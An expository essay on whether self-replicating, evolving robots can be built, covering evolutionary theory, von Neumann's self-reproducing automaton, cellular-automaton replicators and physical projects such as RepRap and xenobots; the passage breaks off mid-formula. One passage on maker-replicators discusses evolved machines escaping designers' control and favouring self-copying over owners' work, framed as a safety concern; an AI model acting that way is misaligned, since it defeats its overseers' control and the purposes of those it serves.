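# Self-replicating robots that evolve: whether they can be built, and what would follow for AI

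## The question and the argument behind it

A self-replicating machine, or self-replicator, is a machine or computer program that, in a suitable environment, makes a copy of itself that can also copy itself. Organisms have done this for billions of years, and because their offspring vary and some leave more descendants than others, they have also evolved. Mathematicians and engineers have worked since the late 1940s on whether machines could do the same, and writers speculated about it long before. Much of the present work belongs to artificial life, the study of lifelike systems in software, hardware and chemistry. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, trace the field to a 1987 workshop at Los Alamos.

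Could people build robots that reproduce and evolve as organisms do, and what would follow if they did? Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, a history of the idea, put these two questions at the centre of the subject. They also raise the possibility that such machines might evolve a general intelligence well beyond what their builders gave them. By 2026 researchers were disputing whether AI systems themselves could come to evolve in this way. The argument for taking the possibility seriously has five premises:

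1. A machine can build a copy of itself.
2. Its copies can differ in ways that their own copies inherit.
3. The differences affect how many copies each machine makes, so selection acts on them.
4. This can continue without a fixed end, producing more and more capable machines.
5. Capability is a matter of behaviour, so nobody has to copy a brain for the result to count as capable.

If all five hold, people could start a process that leads to machines more capable than any they know how to design. Any one alone would make much less possible.

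Copying alone only increases the number of machines. After twenty doublings, one machine becomes just over a million, each as limited as the original. If the machines also vary in ways their copies inherit, later machines will differ from earlier ones, but nothing will make them better at anything. Once those differences affect how many copies a machine makes, the population will adapt, but only in the sense that designs that lead to more copies in that environment will spread. The design that spreads could well be a stripped-down one that does little except copy itself.

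So the premise that the process has no fixed end requires much more than selection. A population could improve for a while, then stop at the best design it can reach. Gershenson and Čejková list open-ended evolution, in which ever more complex forms keep appearing, among the greatest challenges for artificial life in software.

The premise about capability, by contrast, concerns how to judge machines, and its truth does not depend on whether any machine ever copies itself. The argument uses it to answer the objection that a machine with nothing like a brain inside it cannot really be capable. If that objection were right, the only sure route to a capable machine would be brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Answering the objection does not show that evolution would produce anything capable.

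### What counts as copying

Machines already make other machines, and Taylor and Dorin point out that machines probably made every component of a modern phone or toaster. This is ordinary manufacturing, because the toasters a factory makes can't build another factory. A self-replicator has to produce something of its own kind, with the same ability to build. A group of machines would also qualify if together they could build a copy of every machine in the group.

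Self-assembly is also different from self-replication. In self-assembly, loose parts form an ordered structure without a builder, as protein units do when they form the shell of a virus. The shell has no parent and does not go on to make another shell. A self-replicator may use self-assembly for some of its construction.

The "self" in self-replication is a little misleading. "No system is truly self-reproducing," Taylor and Dorin write, because copies always come from a suitable structure and a suitable environment. A program that copies itself needs a processor, memory and an operating system that it did not make, and a virus needs a cell. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues got RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, to multiply in a test tube from a single molecule. The RNA multiplied because the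 experimenters had also supplied its four building blocks and an enzyme that copies it.

Whether a machine can copy itself therefore depends on what its surroundings supply. If they supply enough, copying is trivial, as when a sheet of paper "reproduces" on a photocopier. Taylor and Dorin use a strict definition, in which a self-reproducing machine collects and processes its own raw materials. A robot that clips together ready-made modules meets a much weaker definition. The useful measure is closure, the share of its parts, materials, energy and instructions that a self-replicating system supplies for itself.

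Biologists distinguish an organism's genotype, the hereditary information it carries, from its phenotype, the body and behaviour that develop with the help of that information. In a machine, the genotype corresponds to the description, a stored plan that is copied and passed to the offspring, and the phenotype corresponds to the built machine. Floreano and Keller's *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes robots whose genomes are strings of bits. The bits set the strengths of the connections in a small neural network, which drives the wheels. Mutation changes the bits, while success depends on how the robot moves. All of a robot's descendants can inherit a changed bit, but they don't inherit a dent in its casing.

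Philosophers of biology make nearly the same distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, they distinguish replicators, which make copies of themselves, from interactors, which interact as wholes with their environment and on which selection acts directly. A "replicator" in that literature is usually a gene, so it corresponds to the description, not the whole self-copying machine.

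### What evolution requires

Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals in a population vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and how much parents contribute to later generations is correlated with how much their offspring do. The population will evolve while these conditions hold.

The list does not include genes, cells or life. Lewontin noted that it specifies no mechanism of inheritance and that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, so the argument can apply to machines. In his best illustration, Spiegelman's RNA, copying mistakes produced mutants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows RNA synthesis. With the chemical present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. Starting from equal numbers and with plenty of raw material, the mutant would outnumber the original by about 1,400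 to one after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. The environment therefore determines which differences give an advantage, as well as whether copying happens.

The example also shows that evolution does not need competition for scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use and one divides faster, its share of the population will still grow.

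Philosophers have since refined the conditions for evolution, and some of the refinements bear on machines. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that reproductive success need not be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproductive success. Variation need not be random either. Copying need not be exact, as long as offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation. Bourrat (2019) likewise notes that none of the classical summaries assumes perfect inheritance. Machines that copy themselves imperfectly could therefore still evolve, within limits.

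The speed of reproduction also matters, and counting offspring doesn't measure it. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that always split into two, but one does so faster. Suppose type A takes one day to split and type B takes two. After ten days, a single A has become 1,024 and a single B has become 32. A robot design that halved its own building time would likewise spread faster, even if each machine made no more copies than before.

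Scrapping bad machines is not enough for evolution by natural selection. If the B individuals in a population die of disease more often than the A individuals, and none reproduce, the proportions of A and B change, but Godfrey-Smith is inclined to treat such culling as only part of the process. A company that withdraws its worst robots from service is culling. To complete the process, new robots would have to inherit the survivors' traits.

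Even then, the three conditions cover only one turn of the cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, explaining adaptation also requires assuming that the cycle repeats. Repetition does not guarantee endless novelty, and Lewontin allowed that populations under selection can settle at an equilibrium. The conditions support the first three premises of the argument much better than the fourth.

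They also don't specify who does the copying or the choosing. In Floreano and Keller's experiments, the robots build nothing. The experimenters' procedure picks the genomes of the best performers, pairs and mutates them, and loads the results for the next round. This is breeding, in which an outside chooser, human or program, decides which variants reproduce. Natural selection has no such chooser. Godfrey-Smith regards the distinction as unimportant for biological theory, and he may be right, but it matters a good deal for machines because a breeder can change the goal or stop breeding.

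### Copiers, evolvers and makers

Taylor and Dorin sort self-replicators into three kinds. Standard-replicators make faithful copies of themselves and do nothing else of interest. Evo-replicators make copies with heritable differences, so they can evolve. Maker-replicators manufacture other goods as well as copies of themselves, on instructions from their owners.

A maker-replicator is attractive for economic reasons. Its owner pays for one machine, sends it somewhere people cannot easily work, such as an asteroid, and lets it multiply there before turning the whole population to mining or manufacture. Output grows exponentially as long as materials last. Reliability also matters less, because a machine only has to survive long enough to build its replacement.

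Evolution is a hazard in maker-replicators. Taylor and Dorin report that people working on these machines usually want safeguards against it, since machines that develop unexpected abilities may escape their designers' control. Lewontin's conditions suggest a more specific risk. A maker-replicator divides its time and materials between making goods for its owner and copying itself. A variant that made fewer goods could copy itself faster, and if its offspring inherited the change, they would eventually outnumber the machines that still worked as intended. The variants would not need to be intelligent. Exact copying is therefore a safety feature in machines built for work such as mining, although it prevents the evolution that some people hope to see in machines.

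Researchers have mostly pursued the two ambitions in different media. When Taylor and Dorin wrote in 2020, hardware projects mostly aimed at maker-replicators and had not got past concepts and prototypes, while software projects mostly aimed at evo-replicators and were further along.

### From Descartes to Turing

The idea of machines that reproduce began as an objection to René Descartes, who held that animals are machines and that their reproduction is a purely physical process. He called them "natural automata" in a letter of 1649. In 1683 the French writer Bernard Le Bovier de Fontenelle replied that a male and a female dog-machine, put side by side, will eventually produce a third little machine, whereas two watches never will. In a popular story, Queen Christina of Sweden makes the same objection to Descartes himself, but Taylor and Dorin could trace the story back no further than 1924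 and think it is probably apocryphal.

In 1802 the English clergyman William Paley imagined a watch that contained a mould or a set of tools for making other watches. He used it to argue for God, reasoning that however long the line of watches, someone must have designed the first. Paley's watches were exact copies, so the line never improved, and he did not consider what would happen if each watch differed slightly from the one before.

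Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published in 1859, supplied what Paley had left out. Four years later Samuel Butler, a young Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines", now in his *Canterbury Pieces*. He proposed that "subservience to the use of man" had done for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals. He reasoned that people make more of the machines that serve them, so machines improve. He expected machines to overtake humanity eventually and recommended destroying them all immediately. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, and commentators still disagree about whether he was defending Darwin or mocking him.

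Butler acknowledged that machines depended on people "for even the continuance of their species", and would do so until they had reproductive organs of a kind he could hardly imagine. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he argued that a machine need not copy itself unaided, since many plants cannot reproduce without bees and nobody concludes that they have no reproductive system. This is a fair reply, and an early recognition that replication depends on surroundings. But the machines would still depend on people, who could stop helping them reproduce.

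Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, gave the fuller statement in a talk to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867. He described a machine that learned by tightening the bands between wheels that often turned together. Such a machine might make others like itself, as Paley's watch did. The descendants might vary slightly by accident, and those best suited to their environment would find fuel most easily and stay active longest. Natural selection would then be "in full operation". Marshall's description contains the first three premises of the argument, with no human selecting the machines. Hardly anyone knew of it, because the paper stayed unpublished until 1994.

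Alan Turing proposed a form of selection to solve a practical problem. In the paper where he suggested judging machines by their conversation, he estimated that sixty people might need fifty years to write a program that could pass his test (Turing, 1950). He suggested writing a simpler program instead, a "child machine", and educating it. Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would try one, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can think of a change to fix it.

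Floreano and Keller credit Turing with first proposing, in the 1950s, that Darwinian selection could produce control systems. He had the idea slightly earlier. An entry in Langdon's *Genetic Programming entries for Alan M Turing* quotes a text, first written in 1948, on a "genetical or evolutionary search" with survival value as its criterion. In the 1950 version, however, the experimenter selects among the child machines as a breeder would, and makes each one because they do not copy themselves. Between 1948 and 1953, according to *Who Needs Genomes?* by McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp, the mathematician John von Neumann was working on the reproduction that Turing had left to the experimenter, through a machine that reproduces from a description of itself.

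## How a machine can contain the plan of itself

Whether a machine can build a copy of itself is partly a question of logic. If the idea contained a contradiction, no engineering could make it work, and there were good reasons to suspect one.

Manufacturing suggests one reason to doubt that a machine could copy itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts people make with it. John von Neumann discussed why in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which his colleague Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). A machine that makes another seems to need a complete description of the other machine, as well as rules for building it. The maker would then always be the more complex of the two, so each generation of machines would be simpler than the last.

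Putting a complete plan of a machine inside that machine could also lead to an infinite regress. The plan is part of the machine, so it must include a plan of the plan, and so on. Von Neumann worked out a finite version of this problem for machines laid out on a grid. A list of the state of every cell in a machine of n cells, with punctuation and a few numbers for size and position, takes at least 2n + 12 cells. A machine of 100 cells would need a list of at least 212 cells, which cannot fit inside it.

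In 1959, the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that the idea of a self-reproducing machine is paradoxical. He treated a machine as a mathematical function, which turns inputs into outputs. Defining a function involves specifying its range, the set of things it can produce. If a machine produces itself, the function is a member of its own range. The function and its range would then each have to be specified before the other.

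### One description, used twice

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and devices that weld or cut. The machine catches the parts it needs and joins them. Any machine X made of such parts has a description, written φ(X). The description can be a chain of girders that represents a binary number, with a side piece for each 1 and none for each 0.

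His design has three working units:

- The constructor, A, reads a description φ(X) and builds X, using up the description as it goes. It works for any X.
- The copier, B, turns any description into two identical ones, without interpreting what it copies.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on and off, attaches a description to the finished machine and cuts the machine loose.

None of these units can reproduce on its own. To get a self-replicator, one gives them the description of all three together, φ(A + B + C). C first switches on B, which makes two copies of the description. A then uses up one copy in building a new A + B + C. Finally, C attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it. The new machine is

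(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C),

which is exactly what the process started with.

The regress stops because φ(A + B + C) describes only the three units, not itself. B copies this description for the offspring and needs no plan of it to do so, just as a photocopier can copy a page in any language. The machine therefore uses the same description in two ways, with A interpreting it as instructions and B copying it without interpretation. Von Neumann called copying "the decisive step", because a copier of fixed size can duplicate a description of any length.

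He also argued that the design is not circular. He had defined A and B before mentioning any particular X, and C in terms that apply to every X, so he could then choose A + B + C as X.

The trick also works in ordinary language, as in this instruction: Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:" Anyone who obeys it produces the same instruction. The phrase appears once as an order and once as text to copy, and no third version is needed.

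Rosen's paradox depends on treating a machine and the function it carries out as the same thing. In von Neumann's design, A carries out a function from descriptions to arrangements of parts. The new machine is one of those arrangements, and it can do what its parent did because of how its parts work, so no function has to appear in its own range. Logicians later found that even the kind of function Rosen ruled out need not involve a contradiction. Ordinary set theory does not provide such functions, but one can add an axiom that does. Rosen's argument is therefore a problem for one way of modelling self-reproduction, which von Neumann did not use.

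As described, the cycle leaves the parent without a description, so it cannot reproduce again. Burks pointed out that B could make three copies of the description instead of two, which would leave parent and offspring with one each. The number of machines able to reproduce would then double every generation instead of staying at one.

Living cells also use one description in two ways. They copy DNA without interpreting it, and they interpret it when they build proteins. McMullin and colleagues note that von Neumann first set out his model in 1948, five years before Watson and Crick identified the double helix. In 1944, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger missed the distinction between a description and its execution when he called chromosomes the architect's plan and the builder's craft in one. Rocha's lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* quote the biologist Sydney Brenner's correction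 that the code "contains only a description of the executive function", not the function itself.

### How offspring inherit a change

Suppose the description also covers a device, D, that plays no part in reproduction. A machine A + B + C that carries φ(A + B + C + D) will build A + B + C + D and attach a copy of the same description, so all later generations will have D. Since D can be anything that A can build, the design is both a maker-replicator and an evo-replicator in Taylor and Dorin's terms.

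Von Neumann then asked what happens if one element changes at random. A change in the working units A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing properly. If the change is in the description of those units, the machine builds a defective offspring, which he expected to be sterile. But if it is in the description of D, the offspring has an altered device, D′, and a description of D′, and passes both on. This is an inheritable mutation, so the design meets the second premise of the argument in principle.

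He saw no difficulty in adding devices that would rewrite the description in response to outside events, so that offspring would inherit some of their parent's experience. He thought this was a step towards evolution but needed much more analysis.

He was too pessimistic about changes to the constructor. McMullin and colleagues tested such changes in Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for computer time. They started with a program that reproduced by decoding a description through a lookup table, which was also encoded in the description. A mutation in that part of the description changed how the offspring read its own description. Some lineages with changed tables still reproduced accurately. As a check, the researchers put a descendant's description into the original program, which failed to rebuild the descendant. The tables only swapped one machine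 word for another, so the researchers did not expect these changes to greatly widen the range of what could evolve. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the way machines read their descriptions can evolve.

### Why not inspect the parent?

A machine would not need a stored description of itself if it could examine its own body and copy what it found. In 1949 von Neumann described a tool that would list the parts and connections of any object and build another from the list, and he remarked that the tool could copy itself this way. He thought it was simpler to use a stored description. A machine's parts connect in all directions, which makes it hard to keep track of which ones have been listed, whereas a description in the form of a chain can be followed from one end to the other.

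In a manuscript he began in 1952, von Neumann gave a more fundamental reason for a machine to copy itself from a description instead of by examining the original. To find out what state a working part is in, the machine has to stimulate it, and the stimulus may set off changes elsewhere. The original could then change during the copying, whereas a description stays the same.

Von Neumann also thought that a general procedure for copying machines without descriptions would probably lead to a logical contradiction, related to a paradox that the French mathematician Jules Richard had found. The paradox concerns a numbered list of all the phrases that define a property of numbers. "Being a number n that lacks the property defined by phrase n" is also such a phrase, so it should be on the list, but the property it defines differs from the one defined by every phrase there.

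That suspicion seems too strong as an objection to self-inspection in general. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (Sayama and Nehaniv, 2024) treats self-examination as one of two workable mechanisms. For example, a machine might scan itself line by line and print the copy as it went. The practical reasons for using a description do not always apply either. McMullin and colleagues point out that a program can read any location in computer memory without disturbing it, and the programs in Tierra normally reproduce by copying themselves directly.

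The choice between the two methods still affects what offspring inherit, because a robot that copied its own body would pass on its dents and makeshift repairs along with its design.

### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann wanted to explain how organisms had become more elaborate over time when machines seemed able to make only simpler things. He proposed a critical size below which a machine can make only machines less complex than itself, and above which it can make machines at least as complex as itself. He used "complexity" to mean what a thing can do, not how intricate it looks, and admitted that nobody knew how to measure it. He used the number of parts as a crude substitute and guessed that the critical size was in the millions, given one or two dozen kinds of simple part.

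The argument that machines above the threshold can grow more complex depends on the constructor, A, which can build anything that has a description. A more elaborate D therefore requires a longer chain but no larger A. If a mutation changes the description of D to specify something more elaborate, the offspring will be more elaborate than its parent and will pass the change on. The first machine doesn't need to contain a description of its distant descendants.

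This shows that a route exists, but not that a population would follow it, since a longer description can just as well describe something useless. Von Neumann said that an affirmative answer to the question of evolution would have limited relevance until someone stated the question less ambiguously, including what "efficiency" meant. In his 2011 lecture slides, *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, Barry McMullin suggests that a solution might be a class of constructing machines that covers a wide range of complexity, with mutations connecting the whole class. He adds that each machine in the class should be able to reproduce.

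### From 29 states to Langton's loops

Floating parts were awkward to treat mathematically, so the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested what became known as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, the same rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. A machine on the grid is a pattern of states, and it builds by changing the states of blank cells.

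In von Neumann's version, each cell has 29 possible states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of four neighbours. Some states carry signals as wires do, some combine or split signals, and one is blank. He worked on the design from September 1952 until some time in 1953 but left it unfinished, and Burks showed how to complete it. Salzberg and Sayama, in *Heredity, Complexity, and Surprise*, give the machine's estimated size as 50,000 to 200,000 cells.

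Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first full implementation of von Neumann's design in 1995, using 32 cell states instead of his 29 to simplify the wiring. The body of their machine occupies 6,329 cells and its description 145,315, about 23 times as many. Making one copy takes about 63 billion steps. A simulator running 1,000 steps a second would have needed about two years, so they published the design without seeing it reproduce. By 2008 a much faster simulation method had cut the time to minutes, and William Buckley had published self-replicators that work under the original 29-state rules. Their sizes suggest that von Neumann's guess of millions of parts was too high, although the comparison is loose because a cell is not equivalent to a girder or a muscle.

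Other researchers looked for simpler rules. In 1968 the British computer scientist Edgar Codd showed that a machine of von Neumann's type can work with only eight states per cell. But the machine he designed was enormous. When Tim Hutton built it in 2009, correcting some minor errors, it took about 283 million cells.

In 1984 Christopher Langton, who later founded artificial life as a field, simplified the machine much more drastically by dropping the requirement that it be able to build anything other than itself. His replicator is a loop of 86 cells, each of which again has eight possible states. A short train of signals circulates around the loop. Where the loop meets a projecting arm, each signal splits in two. One copy continues around the loop and the other travels to the tip of the arm, where the signals make the arm grow and turn corners. After four sides the arm closes on itself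 and separates as a new loop with its own train of signals. The loop therefore copies and interprets a description, as von Neumann's machine does, but the description covers almost nothing except a loop.

### Crystals and other trivial copiers

If 86 cells are enough, is copying an achievement at all? A growing crystal repeats its own structure, but nobody counts it as a self-replicator in an interesting sense. Burks gave an even simpler case, a grid in which a cell switches on whenever a neighbour is on, so each "on" cell reproduces itself in the cells around it.

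Some rules copy every pattern. In one such rule, the cells form a single row, each on or off, and a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. Any pattern up to sixteen cells wide, on an otherwise empty row, becomes two copies of itself after eight steps, one eight cells to the left and the other eight to the right. Sayama and Nehaniv discuss rules of this family and point out that the copying is a property of the world's "physics" rather than of the pattern.

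Several people have tried to say what non-trivial replication requires. Burks proposed in 1970 that the replicator should also be a universal computer, a machine able to carry out any computation. As McMullin recounts, Gabor Herman showed in 1973 that this was not enough by designing cells that reproduced like crystals and also contained a universal computer. Langton required that the machine both copy and interpret a description. His own loop meets this requirement, but McMullin suspects that it is trivial too.

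Von Neumann proposed that a self-reproducing machine must also be capable of inheritable mutation. Sayama and Nehaniv adopt this criterion, and Langton's loop fails it because the loop has no viable variants to pass on. Sayama's later evolving loops satisfy it. This is the most useful of the criteria for anyone interested in evolving machines.

### What the proof leaves to engineers

Von Neumann's machine can pass on mutations to its offspring, but Sayama and Nehaniv note that nothing in its world produces any. Its cells follow exact rules without error. Adding random errors would supply variation but could wreck the machine, which Salzberg and Sayama call "powerful yet fragile".

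Von Neumann also assumed that the region around a reproducing machine contains no other active machines, and he warned of "unforeseeable malfunctions" where machines collide. He hoped that such conflicts might also provide a basis for natural selection. McMullin was less optimistic in a 2000 article with the same main title as his slides. He judged the machines too fragile to evolve much in practice, because most disturbances make them disintegrate. This is a serious criticism of the grid version, in which machines that compete for space will collide and probably be destroyed before selection can improve them. This criticism does not affect the general scheme of constructor, copier and description, which cells use successfully.

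The design shows that self-replication involves no contradiction in a world with exact rules and as many simple parts as the machine needs. Von Neumann acknowledged that by taking the parts for granted, one has "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. The choice of parts can even remove the problem entirely, since a machine assembled from parts as capable as whole organisms would explain nothing. He also postponed the question of energy, so his floating machine needed no fuel.

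Real parts also fail. Von Neumann considered a computer with 5,000 vacuum tubes, each operating 100,000 times a second. To run for about seven hours without an error, it would need tubes that failed no more than about once in ten trillion operations, and he did not think tubes were that good. Organisms tolerate imperfect parts by detecting faults and working around them. A large physical self-replicator would need either a similar ability or extremely reliable parts.

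The proof also does not show how much closure a physical machine could reach. In von Neumann's first model, the surroundings supply every finished part, and the machine only provides the instructions and assembles the parts. An engineer who wanted a robot to reproduce from ore and sunlight would still have to work out how it could make parts such as girders.

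## How much of themselves machines have built so far

No machine yet reproduces itself from ore and sunlight. A few robots have assembled copies of themselves from parts that people made, and one kind of 3D printer makes many of its own parts but cannot put them together. These machines differ in the amount and kind of closure they have.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) distinguished several kinds of closure in a paper on a NASA study of self-replicating factories. A system has closure of parts if it can make every component it contains, and closure of materials if it can extract all the materials for those components from its surroundings. It has closure of energy if it generates enough usable power for all the work, and closure of information if it controls the work without a human operator or an outside computer. A system with all four could still take in sunlight and rock, as a plant takes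 in light and carbon dioxide.

Besides being able to make each kind of part, the system has to make enough of them, fast enough. A factory that made one motor a year would need twenty years to supply a robot that has twenty motors.

The full report of the same study, NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), describes a hypothetical robot that "copies" itself by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. A machine that starts from raw rock is at the opposite extreme. Hod Lipson, an engineer whose laboratory built some of the best-known self-copying robots, described self-replication in *The Engineer* as a continuum rather than a yes-or-no property. That seems right, and all the machines people have built are a long way from the raw-rock end.

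### Machines that join ready-made parts

In the late 1950s the British geneticist Lionel Penrose made reproducing "machines" out of wooden blocks with hooks. He lined up loose blocks in a tray and shook it from side to side. The blocks bumped into each other without joining. If he added a pair that he had already hooked together, the pair tilted its neighbours so that they hooked together too. A pair could join in two ways, and each kind of pair produced more of the same kind, which gave the blocks a rudimentary heredity with only two variants. Penrose supplied all the parts, and he supplied the energy by shaking the tray.

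In 1958 Homer Jacobson, an American chemist, demonstrated self-reproduction with a model railway. Cars of two kinds, heads and tails, ran around a loop of track with sidings. A head and a tail parked together on a siding counted as one organism. The pair detected passing cars and switched the track to steer a head and then a tail into the next siding, where they formed a second organism. Reproduction stopped when the sidings were full. The track supplied the power, and much of the mechanism was in the surroundings instead of the organism.

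Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and Lipson at Cornell University built a robot from a stack of cubes, described in *Self-reproducing machines* (2005). Each cube is about four inches (10 cm) on a side, according to *Cornell Builds Robot That Can Reproduce*. A diagonal cut divides it into halves that can swivel against each other, so the stack can bend over, pick up a new cube from a "feeding" station and put it down elsewhere. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* reported that a stack of four cubes copied itself in two and a half minutes. The unfinished copy had to help with its own construction.

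No operator steered the Cornell robot, so it had better closure of information than many later machines. But its closure of parts was close to zero, because each cube arrived with its own machinery, a microprocessor and the complete program for replication. Plates in the floor supplied the electricity. The robot copied itself by joining four of these cubes, each nearly as complicated as the whole robot. Unlike von Neumann's machine, it did not copy its instructions, since every new cube already contained them.

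Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe eight robots that "reproduced" without building anything, by sending each other control code.

### Why a builder might copy itself

A small robot that builds a large structure spends most of its time walking back and forth with one block at a time, so researchers at MIT wanted robots that could copy themselves. In *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues (2022) calculated how much copying would help. Suppose the target is a cube with 2^N blocks along each edge, or 8^N blocks in all. The average trip grows in proportion to the edge, so a single robot needs time proportional to 8^N × 2^N, or 16^N. If it first builds copies until there are 2^N robots, the time falls to the order of 8^N. A mixture that includes larger robots, which carry many blocks per trip, reduces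 it to the order of 4^N.

Sixty-four small robots would build a cube with 64 blocks along each edge roughly 64 times as fast as one. This calculation assumes a steady supply of ready-made blocks at pickup stations.

The MIT team designed blocks that could serve as both building material and robot parts. Each is a hollow frame about 10 cm across that weighs 65 grams and carries power and data as well as load. A robot is a string of these blocks with motorised joints and a gripper at each end, and it moves like an inchworm. In the 2022 paper, however, the robots replicated only in simulation. The physical blocks were joined by magnets, which were too weak. Neil Gershenfeld, who directs the laboratory, told MIT News (*Flocks of assembler robots show potential for making larger structures*) that the team was "almost — but not quite" at the point where one robot makes another and the new robot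 walks away.

In 2024, Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld described a robot that assembled a second robot from eight modules, in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*. They had replaced the magnets between modules with solder joints. Small resistors in each new module melt the solder, and a reliable joint takes about six minutes. Towards the end of the assembly, the first robot could no longer reach high enough, so the unfinished robot moved to where the first could attach the last module.

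This is an advance on the simulation, but the robot had a lot of help. A person fed in every module by hand, and a central computer planned the movements. The motors and microcontrollers were commercial products. In a separate test of walking, the failure rate was 7.1%, mainly because the robot could not detect when a step had gone wrong. The two robots then built a small beam together. They did not build a third robot, so the experiment does not show that copying can continue beyond the first copy.

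### Growing and printing

At Columbia University, Lipson and others have since worked on robots that grow. In *Robot Metabolism* (2024), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built a bar-shaped module called a Truss Link, which is 28 cm long, extends to 43 cm and has a magnet at each end. Their criteria for metabolism are that a robot gets physical help only from other robots made of the same components, and takes only energy and such components from its surroundings.

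Six links crawled together to form a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then joined into a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond dropped off a ledge and folded up into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a gentle slope. In another test, a robot dropped a link with a dead battery and replaced it with one it found.

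A person at a keyboard controlled all of this remotely. Folding into a tetrahedron was the hardest step. The team made 37 attempts while they adjusted the ledge and other obstacles and the operator learned the controls. After the last adjustment, the operator first succeeded on the sixth try. In 2,000 simulations with random commands, the flat diamond with a tail formed in 44.3% of runs, but the tetrahedron never formed. Wyder and colleagues infer from the operator's success that links moving randomly would eventually form one. That is probably true given unlimited time, but a practised operator's success is little evidence of how long random movement would take.

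Their robots grow rather than copy themselves, but one experiment came close to copying. A tetrahedron of six links, with a seventh as a walking stick, stood over a slot in a raised platform, reached down and lifted a flat arrangement of links so that it could close into a new tetrahedron. After the team settled on a setup, this worked in three of ten attempts. If the new tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link, as the earlier one did, it would be the same kind of machine as its helper. People would still have to supply the links, and the bought materials for each cost more than $200.

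The engineer Adrian Bowyer started the RepRap project at the University of Bath in 2005 to develop a 3D printer that could print parts for more printers. The printer melts plastic and lays it down in layers. In 2008 a RepRap printed a set of parts for a second machine, which could then do the same. Early models could print about half of their own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. They could not print their motors, circuit boards, metal rods or heated nozzles, so a person had to buy these and assemble the printer.

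A RepRap therefore makes far more of its own parts than the Cornell cubes do, but people have to do all the assembly. It depends on people to reproduce, as Butler said some plants depend on bees. This has worked well, since hobbyists have built a great many RepRaps.

### Copies made of living cells

The longest line of copies in any of these experiments was made of frog cells. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) let stem cells from early frog embryos stick together in salt water. About 3,000 cells formed a ball that grew cilia, tiny beating hairs that made it swim. They put twelve balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose cells. As the balls swam, they pushed loose cells into piles. A pile of at least 50 cells could stick together and develop into another swimming ball within five days.

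The researchers then moved the offspring to a new dish with fresh cells. In four of five trials the copying lasted one generation, and in the fifth it lasted two. Offspring became smaller and fewer with each generation, until they were too small to develop into swimmers. When the researchers left loose cells in a dish without balls, no offspring formed, so the swimming seems to cause the copying.

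They then used a computer to search for a better shape for the parents, and it found a C with a narrow mouth. In three trials with C-shaped parents, copying lasted three generations on average and four at most, compared with an average of 1.2 for balls. But the researchers had sculpted the C shape by hand, and the parents did not pass it on to their offspring, which were ordinary balls. The improvement probably came from the size of the first offspring, which was closely correlated with the number of generations that followed.

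Gershenson and Čejková had written earlier in 2021 that clusters of this kind, known as xenobots, could neither replicate nor evolve. The claim about replication was out of date within the year. But xenobots have very little closure. Frogs made the cells and supplied them with enough energy for about two weeks, and each cell already had all the machinery it needed to develop into part of a swimming ball, so von Neumann's warning about parts as capable as whole organisms applies to xenobots more than to any robot.

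### Why the last few parts are the hardest

The parts that the machines don't make for themselves are much the same from one project to the next. Motors, chips, bearings and the refined materials in them come from suppliers.

An electric motor needs insulated copper wire, magnetic steel and often permanent magnets. These are made by different processes, none of which resembles printing plastic. The hardened steel balls in a ball bearing are accurate to within about a thousandth of a millimetre, whereas a hobby printer's layers are often a tenth of a millimetre thick. Chips need extremely pure silicon and hundreds of processing steps, in a plant far larger and more complicated than the robot that will use them. A machine that made its own chips would have to include such a plant and be able to reproduce it.

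Refining is difficult because rock contains the wrong elements in the wrong proportions. Freitas and Zachary measure this with an extraction ratio, the mass of soil a factory has to process for each kilogram of product. For any one element it is

R = O / (E × I),

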